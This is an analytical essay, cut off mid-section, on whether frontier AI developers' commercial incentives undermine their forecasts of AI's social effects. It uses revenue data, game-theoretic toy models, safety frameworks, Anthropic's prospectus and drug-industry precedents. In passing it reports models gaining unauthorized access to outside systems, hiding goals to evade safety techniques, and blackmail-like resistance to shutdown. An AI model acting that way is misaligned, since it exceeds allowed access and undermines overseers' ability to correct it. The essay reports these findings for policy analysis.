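# Commercial incentives and whether frontier AI companies can be trusted to forecast and plan for the effects of their products on society

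## What would it mean to trust a developer to forecast and plan for society?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX). China also has several. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, counted models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the leading ones of early 2025.

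Frontier AI companies earn money by selling access to their models. They also publish research on how the models affect society, including people and institutions that never use them, and advise governments on how to respond. Anthropic has an in-house body for such questions, the Anthropic Institute. In November 2026, OpenAI issued AI policy recommendations alongside new commitments on data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Whether anyone should rely on this work depends a good deal on which part they mean and what kind of trust they would be placing in it.

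### The money at stake

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Both companies also quote annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion in its November filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, citing the Wall Street Journal). This comparison overstates Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't. In September, investors who adjusted for the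 difference put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*, citing the Financial Times).

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which the company received $91.6 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies privately bought a further $26.0 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its June offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI, which has not yet gone public, announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Several of these investors also sell the chips and computing capacity that the developers spend the money on.

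Anthropic's spending commitments are larger still, at $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is slightly more than the company's annual revenue, which is about $68 billion at its third-quarter pace. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports that in October, when the main computing contracts came to $630 billion, Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Companies with commitments this large need their sales to keep growing fast.

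### Measuring, forecasting and planning

Handling the effects of AI involves three tasks: measuring effects that have already occurred, forecasting later ones, and planning the response. People who ask whether developers can handle these effects usually treat the three tasks as one. Job losses show how different the tasks are. For example, an insurer might buy access to a model, use it to process claims, and employ fewer claims handlers a year later.

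Measuring the effect means finding out whether the model caused the cuts. The developer has records of what the insurer's staff asked the model to do, how often, and perhaps how well it went. Those records don't show whether the insurer dismissed anyone, or whether it would have done so anyway because premiums fell. To find that out, a researcher needs payroll and unemployment records held by employers, tax offices and statistical agencies, preferably including records for similar insurers that did not buy the model. A government can give a statistical agency the legal power to collect and link these records, while a developer has only its contract with the customer.

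A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date and ideally a probability, so that someone can later score it. Forecasting how many insurance claims handlers will have work in 2029 requires estimating what models will be able to do by then and at what price. The developer probably has the best information on both, since it has seen its own unreleased models and knows its own plans. The forecast also requires estimating how quickly insurers will reorganize, whether cheaper processing will lead them to write more policies, and what regulators will allow a machine to decide. A developer has no special insight into any of these. Forecasting requires almost no authority, and forecasters earn credit through a record of being right.

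Companies also often publish scenarios, which describe what would follow from stated assumptions without claiming that those assumptions will hold. An example is "If a model can do a claims handler's whole job for a tenth of the wage, then most insurers will switch within three years." Such a scenario can be useful, but a company risks little by publishing it, because if insurers do not switch, the company can always say that the assumption failed.

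Planning a response means choosing among options such as retraining, longer unemployment benefits, a tax on the companies that gain and a slower rollout, each of which would help some people and leave others worse off. The planner needs to know what the options cost and what the people affected want, but mostly needs the power to tax, spend and legislate, which belongs to governments. Within a single firm, the employer and the union can agree on parts of the response. Developers have authority over a narrower set of decisions: when to release a model, what it will refuse to do, what it costs and who may buy it.

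Distinguishing the three tasks matters because one document can contain them all. A reader who finds the usage statistics in a company's paper sound may trust its tax proposals equally, although the company's advantage in the statistics doesn't make the proposals more reliable.

### Honesty, competence and the right to decide

Trust in a company can rest on a belief that it is honest, that it is competent, or that it has the right to decide for others. A company can easily have one of these qualities without the others. It can be honest but wrong about the labor market, or competent but unwilling to share what it knows. A company could be both honest and expert and still have no right to decide how much unemployment a country should tolerate. An elected government may have that right but know very little about what is coming.

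Commercial incentives can both encourage and discourage honesty. A developer gains when customers, voters and investors think well of its products, but it also faces penalties for misleading some of those people, which vary by audience. Under American securities law, investors can sue over material falsehoods and omissions in the document a company uses to offer its shares. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's document ran to more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. In it, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year had come from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which would be roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months. A company generally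 faces much less legal risk for what it says in an essay on the future of work.

In the same document, Anthropic wrote of "existential risks to society" and also of bringing forth "an age of miracles". It gave no date or probability for either, so neither is a forecast. Stating a risk in broad terms is honest, but it is also prudent, since shareholders who were warned have a weaker case against the company.

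Commercial incentives affect a company's competence at forecasting mostly through its budgets. A company puts money and good people on questions whose answers help it build or sell, and over time it becomes good at answering them. Even there the results are uneven. OpenAI's $50 billion of annualized revenue was 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to a Wall Street Journal source cited by Landymore. That hope was not quite a forecast, and the jump in OpenAI's computing bill may reflect a change of plan rather than a mistake. Still, these numbers concern OpenAI's own business, where it has the best data and the strongest reason to be right. It is harder to forecast how many claims handlers Ohio will have in 2029, and OpenAI loses less by getting that wrong.

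Of the grounds for trusting a developer to plan for society, the right to decide is the one that incentives can do least to supply. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty requires directors to consider the claims handler but gives the claims handler no vote, however much the company's share classes and board seats restrain its investors. The lack of a mandate is more serious for a developer than for a disinterested adviser, because the developer gains or loses by what it decides.

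### What a conflict of interest is

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge a matter and stand to gain or lose by the verdict, whether or not this distorts their judgment. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court, and nobody takes this as a confession of corruption. Likewise, Anthropic can have a conflict of interest when it reports on AI and jobs even if its researchers are sincere and their findings are correct. The conflict is a reason for readers to want those findings checked.

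We also can't infer from a conflict of interest which way a judgment will lean. A developer gains by describing large savings on labor when it is seeking investors, and by describing small job losses when it faces a worried legislature.

The conflict would matter less if developers paid for all the harm their products did. Some of that harm is an external cost, which falls on people other than the company and its customers and which the company does not pay for. When the insurer cuts its staff, the insurer saves money and the developer collects a fee, while the dismissed worker loses a wage and the state pays a benefit. Neither the lost wage nor the benefit appears in the developer's accounts. Many economists exclude losses that reach people through wages and prices, as these do, when they look for market failures, because someone else gains the corresponding amount. That matters for whether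 the state should correct the market, but it does not change the developer's incentives, since the developer does not pay either way.

Self-assessment is a developer's study of the risks or effects of its own systems. Outside assessment is the study of a developer's systems or conduct by a body that the developer does not own or direct. The two differ in who controls the assessor, so an outside assessor can still have a conflict of interest, for instance if the developer pays for its work.

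### The argument and its rival

With these terms in place, the case against relying on developers runs as follows.

1. Developers profit when people and firms use their models more.
2. Some of the costs of that use are external costs.
3. A developer that estimates those costs, or proposes what to do about them, therefore has a conflict of interest.
4. Conflicts of this kind distort what companies study, believe and publish, often without anyone lying.
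5. Neither the developers' internal rules nor their concern for reputation corrects enough of the distortion.
6. Bodies without the same stake can get the information and skill to do the work tolerably well.
7. So those bodies should assess the effects of AI and plan the response.

Step 1 is close to certain. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the consumption of tokens, the small units of data that models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so the company earns more as customers hand over more work. Price cuts and discounts add to the pressure to increase usage. They cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported, and only more usage can make that up. Step 2 is hard to deny in principle, though people disagree greatly about the size of the costs. Step 3 follows from the definitions.

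The dispute is about steps 4 to 6, which are claims about how companies and institutions behave. Step 6 is the easiest to forget, but the conclusion depends on it, because a biased expert may still do better than a neutral party who is guessing. How much distortion the argument must show depends on how strongly one reads the conclusion. Fairly little would justify having others assess AI as well as the developer, but it would take a lot to justify having them do it instead.

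For planning, a shorter argument supports the same conclusion without step 4. Someone who thinks developers are scrupulously fair can reject that step and still hold that companies have no right to decide who bears the losses from a new technology.

The strongest opposing argument is that developers have the most information and get it first. They train and test a model before anyone else can use it, hold the records of how customers use it, and know roughly what they will build next. Official statistics lag behind changes in the labor market, so an outside body without access to developers' information would be planning for the previous generation of models. When the technology moves this fast, a slightly biased early warning could be more useful than an impartial one that arrives late. Developers also have their own reasons to forecast accurately. A company that has committed $895.4 billion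 to computing needs to know how much work its models will take over, because its sales depend on it.

This is a good argument about forecasting what models will be able to do. It is weaker on measuring job losses, because employers and governments hold half the data, and it has little bearing on who should plan. The part about developers' own reasons also has a gap, because a developer may need to know something without needing to publish it. It could estimate quite accurately how many claims handlers its product will replace, use the number to plan its sales, and tell the public nothing.

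Developers also create some of their lead by disclosing little. Bommasani and colleagues described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed the downstream impacts of AI among the subjects outsiders lack information about. More disclosure, whether voluntary or required by law, would narrow the gap but not close it, because some of the records contain customers' private conversations and some would help competitors or attackers.

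Bommasani and colleagues took a middle position, "trust but verify". They would have governments build on the companies' expertise while setting up ways to check safety claims and risk assessments independently. Taking this position means accepting most of the rival argument about knowledge and most of the numbered argument about conflicts of interest. But it works only where someone outside the company can tell when the company is wrong, which is the point made in step 6. Their report offers little help in judging companies' claims about job losses, because its scope excludes AI's effects on labor.

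## How do commercial pressures affect what a developer learns and says?

A company can leave the public badly informed without lying, because it chooses which research to fund. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The release would earn the company 10 and benefit society by 20, including the company's 10. With probability p, the model causes harm of 200. The company bears a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest.

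The company's expected gain is 10 − 20p, so it releases the model whenever p is below 50%. Society's expected gain is 20 − 200p, which is positive only if p is below 10%. If p is between 10% and 50%, a company that knows p exactly and reports it truthfully still releases a model that is expected to do more harm than good.

Now suppose nobody knows p, except that it is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, and that a study would settle which.

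| Expected gain from release | p is 5% | p is 30% | p unknown (average 17.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| To society | 10 | −40 | −15 |

The company gains from releasing the model in every column, so it would release it whatever the study found, and the study is worth nothing to it. While p is unknown, society does best by holding the model back, which yields 0. With the study, society could release the model in the 5% case and gain 10 half the time, so the study is worth 5 to society. An honest company that spends its money sensibly will therefore study too little.

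The study's value to society depends on who can act on it. If the company alone decides, it releases the model even in the 30% case, and everyone else only learns how much danger they are in. If a regulator can block the release after seeing the result, the study moves society from −15 to 5. But the company then loses its gain of 4 in the 30% case, so even a free study leaves it worse off by 2 on average. A lawsuit or staff revolt that stopped the release would have the same effect.

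A regulator can reverse this incentive by forbidding release until the developer produces a study. The company then earns nothing without a study and 9 half the time with one, so the study is worth 4.5 to it. But the company also has a new reason to skew the study, because in the 30% case, wrongly finding 5% would earn it 4. The rule works much better if someone else can check the study.

Making the company bear more of the harm also helps. The study is worthless to the company unless it bears more than a sixth of the harm, because with a smaller share it would release the model even if p were 30%. Since the company receives half the benefit, bearing half the harm would lead it to release the model only when p was below 10%, as society would want.

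These numbers are invented, and real developers do pay for research on harm. The example is mainly useful for predicting which harms they will study, which are those that cost them money. A developer has a strong reason to find out whether its model leaks an insurer's records, because the insurer would stop being a customer. It has much less reason to find out what happened to the claims handlers the insurer dismissed.

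Companies mostly measure what they need to run the business, even when they study their customers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers of commercial assistants can face a conflict of loyalty when figures on engagement, retention or satisfaction shape how they train the assistant. A company can learn from those figures that people keep using its assistant without learning whether that use is good for them.

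### Racing a rival

Competition makes the problem worse when being first is valuable. Suppose the company has a rival, and each can either release at once, with p at 30%, or spend three months on fixes that cut p to 5%. If they release together, each earns 10. If one releases first, it takes 6 of the other's earnings. Each still bears a tenth of the harm its own model does, and that share is 6 on average if it releases at once and 1 if it waits. The company's expected gains are as follows.

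| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 9 | 3 |
| Company rushes | 10 | 4 |

Rushing earns the company more whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. So both rush and earn 4 each, though each would have earned 9 if both had waited. In general, rushing is more profitable whenever the head start is worth more than the 5 that the fixes save the company, even though the same fixes save society 50 per model.

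A race discourages companies from studying a problem as well as from fixing it. Finding out that p is 30% takes time, and the answer is useful only to a company prepared to wait. Both companies would gain from a rule that bound them equally, so a developer can sincerely ask for regulation that it would not follow alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for legislation to slow the whole industry. He also describes an opposing force he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

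In the table's terms, care now brings a reward in staff and customers, so rushing is the better choice only if the head start is worth more than 5 plus that reward. The evidence for the size of the reward is Amodei's own account, and he grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates might name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The mechanism also requires a practice that candidates can see, and they won't turn down a job over a study that the company never thought of commissioning.

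Competition among a developer's customers can have a better effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for consumers. A firm's cost per unit of output, before the fee, is

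a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data fits each firm's task less well than the firm's own. The term b is the cost of having too little data, β sets how fast that cost falls as data accumulates, and a is the cost that remains with perfect training.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since each can take business from the others by having fewer accidents. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its work helps every firm but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. If the provider sells subscriptions and captures half the gain, ρ is one half, and the firms always do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects about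 a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by the token, which is how Anthropic earns most of its revenue.

Nobody in Tsoy's model gains by being first, so it is not a model of a race. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. The main measure of welfare omits harm to consumers from accidents, though an appendix adds it. The results therefore apply best to errors that cost a paying customer money, and are fairly encouraging about those, but they give no similar reassurance about harm to people who neither sell nor buy the product.

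### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers have made allowances for competition in their safety frameworks, the published rules saying which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

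In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to hold back models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with commitments it would keep even if other companies did not, and a longer list of measures it recommended for the whole industry. It said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, but it made any major delay conditional on both leading the race and thinking the risk of catastrophe was significant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October share prospectus similarly, concluding that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the industry did.

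A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a rival has already exposed the world to a danger, one company's restraint removes little of it and may hand the lead to someone worse. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), illustrated this with numbers. A developer might think things have an 80% chance of going right if it goes first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

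But the developer supplies both numbers, and its rival may make the same two estimates with the companies' roles reversed, in which case both race and at least one of them is wrong. The clauses also require a company to judge its competitors' safeguards, which it knows much less about than its own, when it would benefit from rating them poorly. And if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all the others.

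### Large claims and small ones

A developer has reason to tell investors that its products will be very capable and to tell legislators that they will cause few job losses. It also has reason to play down harm to most other audiences. Customers want a reliable product, and plaintiffs in lawsuits such as those over ChatGPT look for admissions, which makes it expensive to concede that a product has hurt someone.

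Anthropic's prospectus shows both tendencies. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that its central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also found that it treated most problems of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as ordinary engineering problems. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, which suggests speed and low costs to an investor. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also listed this as a risk, since a misaligned model could undermine the work.

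A company's warnings of disaster can also serve as advertising, because they imply that its technology is powerful. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Anthropic filed to sell shares the following month. Amodei may well have been sincere, and such a warning also invites regulation that would burden the company. Still, a company loses less by describing a spectacular future danger than by admitting a mundane present one, such as bad medical advice, for which somebody could sue.

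Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every claim in the same direction. They might be right to discount a developer's claims about capability in a sales pitch, but not in testimony on job losses.

### How honest people reach convenient conclusions

Commercial pressures can distort what a developer learns and says even if nobody means to mislead. Frontier developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, so the people who study a product's harms often own part of the company that sells it. A researcher with $3 million in shares would lose $30,000 if a finding cut the company's value by 1%. Very few findings would do that, and shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. Researchers are probably influenced more by colleagues who have worked for a year on the release, managers who decide on promotions, and their own belief that the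 company is doing good.

Motivated reasoning is the habit of holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. Its effect can be large even when every step looks responsible. Suppose a test for some harm is right 80% of the time, whether or not the product is harmful. Researchers accept a reassuring result at once, but accept an alarming one only if a second run agrees.

If the runs are independent, a harmful product now fails both with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the team misses the harm 36% of the time, up from 20% with a single test. False alarms fall from 20% to 4%. Repeating a surprising test is good practice, but it is a mistake to repeat only the tests that came out badly. Sponsorship bias, the tendency of company-funded studies to favor the company's product, could arise this way without fraud.

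When a test is hard to interpret, people can more easily find the answer they were hoping for. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed that its models increasingly find ways around some of its safety techniques, for instance by hiding their goals, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Concern for reputation can stop research even before anyone collects data. A company that studied a danger and released the product anyway looks worse in court and in the newspapers than one that never studied it, and plaintiffs' lawyers can demand its internal reports. This is the study that costs the company 2 in the example above. Managers can prevent such a study without forbidding it, by calling the question premature or giving the budget to a project with a clearer use.

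Owning shares has not kept Anthropic's employees quiet about catastrophic risk, the largest danger. Nolan notes that they have discussed it publicly, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that worry about it exists "within our organization". It is harder to tell whether staff speak as freely about smaller harms.

### What rewards accuracy

Liability discourages willful ignorance when courts ask what a careful company would have known. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield them. He also thinks liability is insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

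A developer may not bear all the harm it causes, partly because a company can't lose more than it has. A disaster costing ten times the company's worth hurts its shareholders no more than one costing exactly its worth, so the company's share of the harm shrinks as the harm grows. Insurance might not cover the rest. According to Nolan, Anthropic itself warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Much harm also gives nobody grounds to sue. For example, a claims handler who loses a job to a well-functioning model generally can't sue the developer.

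Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the customer firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability increases safety spending if extra training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending can fall.

Companies also have a commercial reason to forecast accurately, at least internally. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic admitted it had underestimated how much computing it would need. Overestimating would leave it paying for idle machines, so it loses money if it errs in either direction.

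Customers reward candor as well as quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that companies may have to reveal even bad news, because buyers take silence as a sign of something worse. For example, five developers might have models with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers who pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody reveals a score, customers expect the average, 60, so the developer with 100 gains by publishing. The other four average 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too. That lowers the average of the rest to 40, and the developer with 60 follows, then the one with 40. The last developer may stay silent, but customers can infer that its score is 20.

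This works only if several things hold:

- A developer can prove its score, and proving it costs little.
- Customers know that the developer has measured it.
- Customers pay less for a bad score.

The second condition fails easily with AI. If customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test, they will treat its silence as only mildly bad news, which gives the company a reason not to run the test.

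Market pressure to disclose a product's harms fails when the people harmed are not customers. An insurer choosing a model to process claims will pay less for one that makes expensive errors, so developers have reason to publish error rates. But the insurer will not pay less for a model that puts claims handlers out of work, and may well pay more, since lower staffing is part of what it is buying. A developer that stays silent about job losses therefore loses no sales. The claims handlers might correctly assume the worst from that silence, but they are not the ones buying the model, so they cannot respond by refusing to buy it.

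Other people could punish silence on their behalf. Voters and legislators can treat a missing study as a bad sign, and staff can threaten to leave, but these groups act more slowly than a customer changing suppliers. A professional duty might be more effective. Lange argues that developers of assistants that people come to rely on owe those people loyalty, care, good faith and candor, whether or not a breach causes harm. That would oblige a developer to be open even where the market did not reward it. But Lange derives these duties from the relationship between a developer and its users, so the developer would not owe them to the claims handler either.

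### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Investors can sue a developer for concealing information in a prospectus, so it should be among the most careful documents the developer publishes. Regulators do not vouch for a prospectus in advance, and Anthropic's carries a notice that none has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. Anthropic's section on risks was still unusually long. Ortutay reports that it ran to well over twice the length of SpaceX's, which took up 38 pages. Mills put it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

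Some of the warnings are surprising for a sales document. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. It also acknowledged that its success depends on building the most capable models, and that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic was thus describing its own position much as the race model does.

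But the company wrote the warnings for shareholders, whom the filing exists to protect. Ortutay quotes a similar passage on capabilities advancing faster than safety, which lists accidents, regulatory intervention and damage to the company's reputation, then concludes that these "could adversely affect our business". The passage presents harm to the public as something that could in turn harm shareholders. Before the filing, the website The State of AI had predicted this kind of "translation", arguing that securities law is written as if the worst outcome is financial.

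In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The filing does, however, contain a passage, quoted by Nolan, in which Anthropic warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries and "harm society". The warning includes no estimate of how large these effects could be, so planners can do very little with it.

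Mills calls the filing an "unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both can be right, because the filing was candid compared with other prospectuses but milder than what Anthropic's own chief executive has said. According to Nolan, he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but Anthropic gave investors no such figure.

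The broad warnings are weak evidence that a company will speak against its interest, because they protect it in court and did not stop investors from buying the shares. The specific admissions are stronger evidence, because they gave investors and competitors facts to use against the company. But the law penalizes leaving out material facts, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic would have disclosed voluntarily.

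Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated to investors how much it would give up for safety. A month later Amodei wrote for the general public that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The two statements need not conflict, but each emphasizes what its audience would prefer to hear.

### The six-week delay

The training delay of November 2026 is a better test of whether companies ever act against their interest, because no law required it. Anthropic sold its shares that month, and on November 30 Amodei announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei presented the essay as a sequel to one in September that had called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals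 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

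Anthropic's delay of its new model is evidence that developers sometimes give up money for safety. Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in six weeks at its third-quarter pace, but it keeps selling its existing models during the delay. The delay therefore costs it only what the new model would have added, plus the revenue from any customers who leave for a rival and stay there. That could still be a lot of money. The delay also went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus a month earlier.

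A skeptic could plausibly argue that Anthropic also benefited from the spending, since better security protects its most valuable property, better alignment makes a better product, and the announcement supported its case for laws that would slow its competitors too. But if any benefit to the company turns a sacrifice into self-interest, nothing a company does can count as a sacrifice, and calling its actions self-interested doesn't help predict what developers will do. It is more useful to compare what the company gave up with what the public received.

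The delay looks modest on that comparison. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

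Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on better models. Lifland estimates that following it throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The rule could therefore cause a longer delay than the more dramatic measure that made the headlines.

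The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it is not a neutral judge of whether a delay is long enough. Its estimate also measures only time. Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment, and six weeks of good work on those could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Nobody outside the company can yet say how much the work achieved.

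Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, Jacob Young, answered that a false claim this public would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. That is reasonable, but it relies on an employee who knows the training schedule and is willing to accuse an employer whose shares they probably own. Anthropic could settle the question by showing an outside assessor its earlier schedule and how it used its computing capacity from November to January.

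## What has happened when other industries judged their own products?

Frontier AI companies have sold their models for only a few years, so there is little evidence of how well the companies judge them. Older industries have a longer record. Drug companies, an oil company, factories in India and Facebook all assessed their own products or pollution, or paid someone else to do it, and outsiders later checked some of the results. The process failed at a different point in each case.

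### Drug trials

Companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on when prescribing drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organization Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

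Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. That gap is large enough to mislead a doctor, though in this example most of the favorable sponsored studies would have been favorable without sponsorship.

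Sloppy research doesn't seem to explain this sponsorship bias. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment.

Those checks concern how well researchers carried out a trial, but even in a well-run trial, the sponsor can choose a question that suits it. For example, a company could compare its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one. Even if it assigned patients perfectly at random and blinded everyone involved, the new drug would look better than it is. A company can also leave a disappointing trial unpublished, so no reviewer grades it.

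Companies can also get favorable research by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". If scientists disagree about methods, a company can fund the ones whose methods tend to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. Those scientists then publish more and win promotion, without anyone having to change their mind or hide anything.

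Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, so companies presumably run them on products they expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the industry-sponsored trials in its sample, results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies' choice of products might explain that difference too. But it would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. That finding comes from only six of the papers that Lundh and colleagues pooled.

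Companies may judge their products more strictly when they need an accurate answer themselves. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal studies are too optimistic. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favor of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 studies without industry sponsorship.

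Nearly all of this evidence is about benefits. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favorable results. Their review can't establish that drug companies understate the dangers of their products.

### ExxonMobil's climate forecasts

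The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, did good climate research, but its executives' public statements were a problem. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists and found 16 projections of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, mostly with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

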